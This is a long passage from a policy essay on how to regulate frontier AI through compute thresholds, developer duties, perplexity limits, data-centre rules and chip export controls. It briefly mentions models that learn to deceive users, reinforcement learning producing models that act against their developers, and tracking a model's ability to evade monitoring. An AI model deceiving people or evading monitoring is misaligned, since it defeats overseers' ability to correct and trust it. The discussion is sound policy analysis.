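An earlier Idaho bill took a different approach but failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) reports that the bill called AI a "general-purpose technology" that should not face special or discriminatory regulation. This principle conflicts with the case for separation. Sastry and colleagues want rules that apply only to frontier AI, so as to protect other users, but under the Idaho principle legislators should not single out AI in this way.

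Opponents suspect that these laws will mainly benefit large companies that want to build data centres without local interference. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, argues that no right is absolute and that the right to compute ends where there are "legitimate government reasons" for regulating access to AI, such as protecting children from harm or older people from scams. However, Montana's act does not claim an absolute right, and it already lists fraud and harmful deepfakes as compelling interests. The disagreement is over how strong a reason the government needs. A legitimate reason is enough under the ordinary test for economic regulation, but these laws are meant to require a stronger one.

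### What a state law can do about federal controls

A state law of this kind cannot limit federal controls on chips, because under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Montana's act disclaims any power to preempt federal laws, and its definition of a government entity covers only the state, its counties and its towns. The Commerce Department can therefore still regulate the export of a chip from Montana, or remote access to one.

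In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot compel state officers to administer a federal scheme, so Montana could refuse to help with federal inspections. Such a refusal would make little difference to export controls, because the Commerce Department can issue licences without state help.

Even against state controls, these laws protect less than their language suggests. Montana's act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or make an exception. Montana's courts could prevent that only if they agreed with the legislature's finding that the state constitution already contains a right to own and use computational resources. New Hampshire's failed amendment would have put the right into the constitution itself. The laws therefore mostly restrain cities, counties and agencies, which have had little to do with frontier training. The rules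 critics fear most, such as a national licensing system or locks inside the chips, would almost certainly come from the federal government, and only Congress, the president or the federal courts could stop them.

### Regulating scale instead of content

Doctorow and the critics of the uranium comparison show that nobody has a perfect filter for computer programs, but this does not prove that every rule on computing must be too broad.

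Computer science supports the claim about filters. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. An inspector sorting dangerous programs from safe ones will therefore make mistakes, however good the tools. But Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, and a meter can still count the program's operations up to 10²⁶ without anyone analysing what they do.

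Defenders of controls on AI chips reply that the rules can depend on scale. Sastry and colleagues would regulate large-scale computing and ignore small clusters, whatever those clusters run. Doctorow's filter has to recognise a forbidden program on millions of machines whose owners are trying to defeat it. A rule on scale only has to find a few very large installations, most of them owned by companies that regulators can locate and hold to the law. Such a rule affects few people, but it covers large installations whatever they are used for. Exempting large climate models would require regulators to check what is being run, but only at a handful of sites.

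The reply is a better defence of some proposals than of the rules already in force, about which the critics are partly right. American export controls apply chip by chip, so a foreign university that wants eight H100s for chemistry may need the same kind of licence as a company that wants 80,000 for language models.

Opponents of chip controls also argue that a narrow rule will not stay narrow. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs official approval to run a powerful home server. Both work at the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws. Like the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, they want government to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They cite SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a step in the wrong direction. They accept that its thresholds were meant for the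 largest developers, but say it would have set a "permission slip precedent" for lower thresholds.

The distance from SB 1047 to the family's server is considerable. The bill's main threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A server with one H100, running at its peak 16-bit speed for a year, performs about

989 × 10¹² × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations,

which is about 3,200 times too few. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, a server at the same price would close that gap in 23 to 29 years. SB 1047 also required the training to cost more than $100 million, and this would have exempted the family however cheap computing became.

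The calculation is less reassuring if regulators lower the threshold. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a regulator who wants to keep covering that capability has to keep lowering the threshold. Even if the number of operations needed only halved each year, the family's server would reach the threshold in about eight years. Keeping the cost condition would still protect the family, but the rule would then miss cheap models with capabilities that the regulator once considered dangerous. Barkley and Chinault's prediction could therefore come true without bad faith, because even a regulator who cared only about safety would face steady pressure to include smaller machines.

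Banking offers a precedent for both sides. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, whatever the money is for. Treasury officials set that threshold in the early 1970s, and it stayed the same for half a century while prices rose about sevenfold, so the rule came to cover much smaller sums in real terms. Customers learned to split their deposits to avoid reports, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Regulators later required banks to report suspicious activity as well, which added judgements about purpose to a system originally based on the amount alone. Yet most people still deposit their wages without anyone filing a report.

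## The case for regulating developers and uses instead of computers

Most critics of chip controls still want some rules for AI. Many would regulate how people use AI, the models themselves, or the companies that build them. A law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities does not affect a physicist's computing cluster, because the physicist has no such models to test.

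### Duties on uses

In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard argues for regulating uses of AI. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or to pen and paper, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. If the law demands that guarantee, developers can give it only by keeping the model away from most people. Howard expects licensing to leave the most powerful models with a few companies and governments, and he considers such concentrated power a serious danger in itself.

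The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), using phishing as one example. A model cannot distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, so refusing such requests would also turn away honest customers. Mail filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud because they can check where a message came from and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give regulators time to adapt. Their argument is weaker for harms that a single misuse could cause before anyone had built a defence.

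In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that rules on use can handle the most distinctive risks of frontier AI. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers cannot detect or repair the fault, and may be deceived themselves.

Rules on use can also affect far more people. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to things like jobs and loans. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have needed this paperwork just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law does not regulate computers, but it applies to more than frontier AI.

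### Duties on models

Most legislators who want to regulate frontier AI have started by defining a special class of model. The 2023 US executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models", and the EU uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these terms are not synonyms, although both are meant to single out the most advanced systems.

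The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models that carry systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

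A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show whether it meets that definition, so Article 51 presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on evidence such as test results or the number of business users, and can amend the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

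The chapter puts no duties on cloud or chip companies as such. The security duty comes closest because it covers the model's physical infrastructure, but the model's provider is responsible for meeting it. A developer that rents its machines therefore has to secure that protection through its contract with the cloud company. Google, which both rents out compute and trains models, has duties under this chapter only because of its models.

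*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why drafters based thresholds on compute. Compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, officials can define and check it fairly easily, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the correlation between training compute and capability is already weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer could also combine hundreds of small models into one system, and a test applied to each model would not capture what the system can do.

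Even counting the operations used to train a model is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the operations that produced artificial training data, or those of a run that failed and had to restart. Operations used to produce artificial data count under the recitals of the EU's AI Act. California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) but not artificial data. The same model could therefore be above one threshold and below the other even if both were set at the same number.

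### Duties on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would assign duties based on company size. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A drug company that spends $2 billion on computing to simulate molecules would be exempt, because the definition covers only work towards models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

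Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow the idea of regulating companies instead of their products from finance. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, since a maker's actions don't usually make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A laboratory might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of its models would cover neither. Regulators who supervise the company also don't have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, because the developer can report regularly on everything it is training or running.

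A company could try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so an artificial restructuring would be easy to notice.

A trigger of this kind does little to determine how strict the rules should be. They could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. A 2026 article in Lawfare describes one option that US executive branch officials are considering, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and the federal courts.

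### The tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 classifies developers by the models they train and by their revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

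Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Much of the plan concerns the company itself, including its internal governance and how it protects unreleased models, so the Act already does part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

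New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same two tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, adds a light form of registration. A large frontier developer must file a statement naming its main owners and a contact person before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The state publishes a list of filers and charges them for the cost of running the scheme. Unlike California, New York exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

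| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
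| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Duties on cloud and chip companies as such | None | None | None |

Both states reserve these fines for large developers, as defined by revenue. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but sold nothing could therefore train a frontier model and have legal duties, but not face these fines for breaching them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which is based on a company's spending, would include that start-up.

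Neither state law requires a cloud company to identify its customers or a chip company to track its products, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on cloud operators. New York's bill sets a daily penalty for "any person" who "operates a large frontier model" without a filed statement, but the same section requires that statement only from large frontier developers. The bill never defines the quoted phrase about operating a model, which might otherwise seem to cover a cloud company hosting somebody else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, also places companies that only host or build on other developers' models outside the developer definition.

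SB 53's section on computing infrastructure creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud cluster that would give more researchers access to computing power.

### Counting compute without controlling it

All three laws count operations to decide who has duties, which is very different from controlling who may have chips. Similarly, American family-leave law applies to private employers with at least 50 workers. An employer might stop at 49 to avoid it, just as a developer might stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, but the law does not limit how many people anyone may employ.

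The difference matters most for everyone below the threshold. Under an export control, a foreign university may need permission before it receives a single chip, and the seller has to check. Under SB 53 a developer adds up the operations in its own training runs, and no seller or landlord has to ask what a customer is doing. A university with 300 H100s, all working on one model at their peak 16-bit speed, would need

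10²⁵ ÷ (300 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 13 months, to reach the EU's threshold, and nearly 11 years to reach California's. Its staff can safely ignore both.

Large users of computing power who do not build AI are exempt too. SB 53 would not cover a national laboratory's climate simulations, however many operations they took, because they do not train a foundation model. On the most natural reading of the text, a company also does not become a frontier developer by adapting a frontier model it has downloaded, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used.

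These laws therefore do well on separation in law and in effect, but are weakest on separation in technique. The developer holds the records showing how many operations a training run took, so an official who doubted the figure would have to audit the developer or ask the company that supplied the machines.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Better training methods make compute thresholds stale, and one alternative is to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for such things as solving problems and writing working code. Perplexity measures the result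 of the first stage. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear at between 0.68 and 0.70. He suggests that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, with a concrete milestone for each limit.

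OpenAI published scores for 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the scores had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Pachocki has in mind an agreement among developers, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers. Unlike a threshold based on counting operations, it would still cover a model trained by a more efficient method, because it measures what the model learned regardless of how much hardware that took. Applying it would not require inspecting chips.

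In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, values perplexity as a research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The most damaging is that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses the capability gained through reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but o1 reached 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, at 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A law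 based on those scores would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing the training to worsen the score without making the model worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but to catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data.

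Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing laboratories is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average per token is 0.70. If the other divides it into 1,250, its average is 0.56, and the lower average makes it look far more advanced. Averaging over characters would fix this particular problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test,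 and they support the proposal, despite its faults, as one part of a wider system.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress.

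Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't be sure of the results before training. California has told its Department of Technology to favour definitions that let developers know in advance whether the law applies to them, and tests that outsiders can verify. Counts of computing operations meet both criteria reasonably well, which is probably why legislators keep returning to them.

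### Developers who stay silent

None of these measures helps a regulator find an unknown developer. A model's perplexity can't be measured until someone hands the model over, and SB 53 relies on developers to recognise that the law applies to them. They have only a modest incentive to come forward. New York's penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". Fines for other missing documents could add millions, but only after officials had found the company.

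Well-known developers may also be unwilling to keep their safety commitments. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its safety plan, but the developer writes the plan and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for stronger rules, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

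Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. The EU's chapter applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and New York's law applies to models deployed or operating in the state. A laboratory in another country that serves only its own government would fall outside both.

One objection is that regulators need to monitor computing infrastructure to find such a developer. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up pretraining by tracking the computing power and energy they use. On this view, rules on developers look separate from computing only because they assume that somebody else is watching the infrastructure.

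Defenders of these rules can accept much of this. Tax inspectors can ask banks for a suspected evader's records without anyone needing a licence to hold money. An official with grounds for suspicion could likewise ask one cloud company about one customer. A frontier project is difficult to keep secret because it needs hundreds of millions of dollars and a large staff. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those whose job includes dealing with safety risks. A company trying to hide might not have any such employees, and its other staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

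This is a good answer for a developer in California or New York, but not for a foreign government's laboratory, whose employees and cloud provider will not comply with an American subpoena. Rules on developers were never likely to bind that laboratory, so a country that wants to slow it down has to use export controls, which also affect foreign chemists and drug companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that supervising a few large companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit to having no very good answer. Strict rules on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose spending heavily to make power grids and other critical systems harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models, whose developers would still need supervision.

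## The case for governing computing infrastructure as a whole

Some people would regulate data centres and cloud services regardless of what runs on them. Some of them worry about the market power of a few cloud companies, and others about security, dependence on foreign suppliers, or the strain that very large data centres put on the local grid. These problems all predate frontier AI, and a rule on frontier AI alone would leave most of each in place.

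### Market power

In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Some railroads owned coal mines, and could ruin a rival mine by overcharging it or sending it too few wagons. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) draws on the law developed for railroads, telephone networks and electricity companies. It finds that a few companies dominate several layers of the AI industry, and that some of these companies have stakes in more than one layer. Google, for example, rents out chips and trains its own models, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

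Ties between AI developers and computing companies can be very close. Microsoft says it built a machine near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, for OpenAI's exclusive use. A developer with no such partner has to rent from companies that compete with it. Sarah Myers West helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group, which quotes her as saying that any serious developer will have "core dependencies on resources that are largely concentrated in only a few firms". She and Jai Vipra wrote *Computational Power and AI*, which the institute published in September 2023.

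A *non-discrimination* rule is one remedy. If Google had 20,000 chips free, and its own model team, a rival laboratory and a weather forecaster all wanted them, it would have to offer all three the same terms, though it could still give a discount to anyone who committed for three years. *Structural separation* would go further by forbidding one company to own both the cloud business and the model team, so the owner of the chips would have no model team of its own to favour. A government could also build a public cloud, as California plans to do on a small scale with CalCompute.

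None of these remedies requires a definition of AI. Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud and competes with Amazon's video service, so it faces the same conflict of interest as AI developers do, but a rule that protected only AI developers would not cover it. Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist who has testified to Congress on chips, describes data centres in general as a concentrated market where Congress could improve competition and security and protect people from rising electricity costs.

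Structural separation would also help people who care mainly about frontier AI. A separate cloud company could check its largest customers, as Heim and colleagues want, without Google having to check itself. A duty to serve everyone fits less easily with their scheme, which depends on providers turning some customers away. The two are compatible if the law defines which customers a provider may refuse, just as a telephone company with a duty to serve the public can still cut off a fraudster.

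Microsoft (2024) disputes that the cloud is concentrated in a few companies. It compares the public cloud to the steel that made skyscrapers possible, and says many thousands of developers already build AI in data centres owned by a long list of competitors, including Oracle, IBM, several Chinese companies and smaller specialised entrants. DeepSeek is a harder case for the antimonopoly side. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman acknowledges that this small Chinese company matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. This weakens the claim that only a giant can train a good model, but it does less to weaken the argument about the cloud, since a company with millions of users still needs data centres to serve them.

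### Security

In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted banks, games and messaging apps at the same time. A regulator trying to prevent such outages has no reason to ask which customers were using AI. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) say that concentration threatens national security and resilience as well as competition. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), from Vanderbilt University, treats the cloud itself as something to regulate.

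Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a blueprint for regulation published in May 2023, supported Sam Altman's call for licensing highly capable models and proposed a second licence for the data centres that host them. It cited telecoms networks as the precedent. To get a licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly for compliance with export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud" they used, which could be their own if it met the standards. In sensitive cases the operator would also have to know who was using the model, and it might have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

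The second licence formally covers only data centres that host these models. But a data centre has one perimeter fence and often one network, so its other tenants would share the cost of the higher standard and some of the benefit.

One rule in the blueprint reaches beyond frontier models. An AI system that controlled higher-risk critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, could run only on licensed machines, and their operator would have to be able to intervene if the software's own controls failed. A fairly small model could fall under this rule if it acted autonomously and could cause large-scale harm. Microsoft would thus add a duty for whoever owns the computer, while Montana puts its duty on whoever uses such a system. Thierer saw the blueprint as the start of a battle over "computational control".

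Jason Matheny of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, has suggested that computing providers screen computational processes as well as customers. Screening a process means looking at what the rented machines are doing, so a geneticist's work would be screened in the same way as a language model.

For someone worried about all dangerous computing, that breadth is an advantage, because a criminal can rent GPUs to crack stolen passwords without using any AI. The drawback is a loss of privacy. *Compute Monitoring*, an article from a Harvard law journal, warns that this kind of visibility could infringe civil liberties, and notes that the largest providers have worked hard to keep customers' data private, including by using encryption. To screen processes, they would have to undo some of that work for all their customers in order to catch a few.

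### Sovereignty in the European Union

The EU is considering the Cloud and AI Development Act, a law on computing infrastructure as a whole. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a research briefing, describes the Act's purpose as making up for Europe's lack of computing capacity and reducing its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. According to the Parliament's summary, the Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It was still a proposal when the Parliament updated the briefing on 18 November 2026.

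The proposal takes its definition of a data centre from an EU regulation on energy statistics, and the definition does not mention AI. Member states where companies are building data centres would have to designate "acceleration zones", in which permits could take no more than 12 months. A bank's data centre would qualify on the same terms as an AI company's. Cloud companies that sell to public bodies would have to meet one of four "assurance levels", whatever software the public body was running. The upper three levels require an independent audit.

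The text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that approach, reach or exceed the state of the art. This definition helps determine which projects are eligible for support, and a frontier project involving at least three member states could receive computing time on national and EU machines. Duties on dangerous models remain in the AI Act, so the EU would govern infrastructure and frontier AI under two laws with different purposes.

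According to the briefing, several European organisations support the proposal, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. The EU wants public customers to treat cloud companies differently depending partly on which country controls them. Narechania and Sitaraman are worried about a different kind of discrimination, in which cloud companies favour some customers over others.

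### Data-centre moratoria in the United States

American legislators have been moving in the opposite direction. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new bills on data centres in 12 months. About 11 percent of the bills in the 2026 legislatures offered or increased incentives to build, compared with 32 percent in Bernard's count a year earlier. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

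New York was the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, signed on 14 July 2026, suspends environmental permits for certain data centres above 50 megawatts, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts in 2025. The order cites demand from AI, cloud computing, streaming and other computing operations, according to isoclivecivic's newsletter summary, *New York State E.O. 62* (2026).

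New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill. *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (Davis Polk, 2026) describes a one-year pause on permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. The bill was on its way to the governor in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). In Virginia, Senator Russet Perry has proposed a three-year halt to approvals from July 2027. The halt would also cover related energy infrastructure, according to *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026). Washington's governor backed tighter rules in December, but *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that environmental justice groups want a moratorium there too.

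A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, does try to define an AI data centre. A site counts if it meets either of these tests:

- people use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined; or
- its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has cooling that brings liquid to the hardware.

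The second test does not refer to AI. A rack of four servers with eight H100s each would need more than 20 kilowatts, since the chips alone draw 22.4. But El Capitan, the supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, so its site would also be an "artificial intelligence data center", even if nobody there had ever trained a model. The laboratory could not upgrade it during the moratorium. A large conventional data centre might also qualify because of one dense rack.

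The bill would also ban exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" to countries without comparable laws. This hardware includes almost anything with a chip in it, but the ban applies only to hardware meant for AI data centres or for AI at scale. The bill defines "AI data centre" only for its section on construction, so an exporter would have to guess what the term means.

| Measure | Data centres covered | Does the test refer to AI? | Position in late 2026 |
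|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | All, with further rules for cloud companies | No | Proposal |
| New York Executive Order 62 | Certain sites above 50 megawatts | No | In force |
| New York Responsible Data Center Development Act | New sites of 20 megawatts or more | No | Passed, on its way to the governor |
| Virginia bill | New sites | No | Proposed |
| Federal moratorium bill | Sites that meet either test above | Only the first test | Introduced in both chambers |

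In June, Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the bill in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, described the legislation as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

A moratorium on new data centres would mostly affect AI, even if its rules did not mention AI. The IEA's projections imply that AI will account for roughly three quarters of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030. The moratorium would also delay the conventional computing that makes up the other quarter. These figures are global, and the proportions in New York or Virginia may differ.

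### Objections and replies

A rule that covers all large data centres needs a reason that applies to all of them. New York's order has one, since 50 megawatts of streaming puts the same load on the grid as 50 megawatts of AI. The federal bill is harder to defend. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders' office presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", which doesn't justify stopping a laboratory from improving its simulations. The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium cover electricity bills, climate change and union jobs as well as federal approval of AI products. Sanders could reply that the bill needs a test based on a site's physical features, because an owner can call a new site a simulation centre and load different software later. That is a real problem, but exempting national laboratories would barely weaken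 the bill.

Microsoft's support for licensing also raises the suspicion that a licence would protect it from competitors, since a company that already employs thousands of security staff can meet a new standard far more cheaply than a start-up with one building. Microsoft answers that the licence would be open to other operators and that developers would have "several vendors from which to choose". An antimonopoly lawyer would object to a market with so few vendors. Utility law has usually imposed duties on companies that hold such privileges, so a regulator could require every licence holder to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, though Microsoft's blueprint did not propose this.

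Rules that cover all computing infrastructure may also do little to govern frontier AI. A moratorium on new data centers leaves existing clusters running, and a developer barred from building in New York could move the project to Texas. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, a Brookings article by Turner Lee and West, argues for holding the companies accountable. Non-discrimination rules could make supervision harder by giving more developers access to large clusters, and a cloud company could follow those rules and still host a dangerous model.

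Supporters of the wider rules can accept this, since most of them set out to solve other problems. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, drew lessons about AI from nearly two centuries of non-discrimination in telecoms, but also asked the Senate for mandatory testing of models before release, with different treatment for models that anyone can download. The testing requirement would apply to AI models and work the same way whether or not Congress regulated the cloud.

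## Can AI chips be told apart from other chips?

Any rule on AI chips needs a way to identify them, and American export law contains the most detailed attempt so far. The Commerce Department has rewritten its definition several times since 2022, often because a company had designed a chip that fell just outside the limits.

### The export-control test

The department keeps a list of goods that exporters may need a licence to ship. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Under the first version of 3A090, from October 2022, a chip had to meet two main conditions to be covered. It had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of speed almost identical to total processing performance (TPP), and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters in large training runs because thousands of chips constantly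 exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle.

NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. To keep selling in China, the company offered the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the H100, selling a modified version called the H800. These sales were legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then learned that chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models almost as well as those it restricted. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test for data exchange speed and added two others.

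One of them uses performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

The area used to calculate density includes only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors, and leaves out separate memory. Newer chips fit more arithmetic into the same space, so density is a rough guide to how advanced a chip is. CSET explains that a buyer who can't get one chip with a TPP of 4,800 might buy three with a TPP of 1,600. BIS probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 for that reason, but that limit alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, so BIS needed the density test, which exempts many of the older chips.

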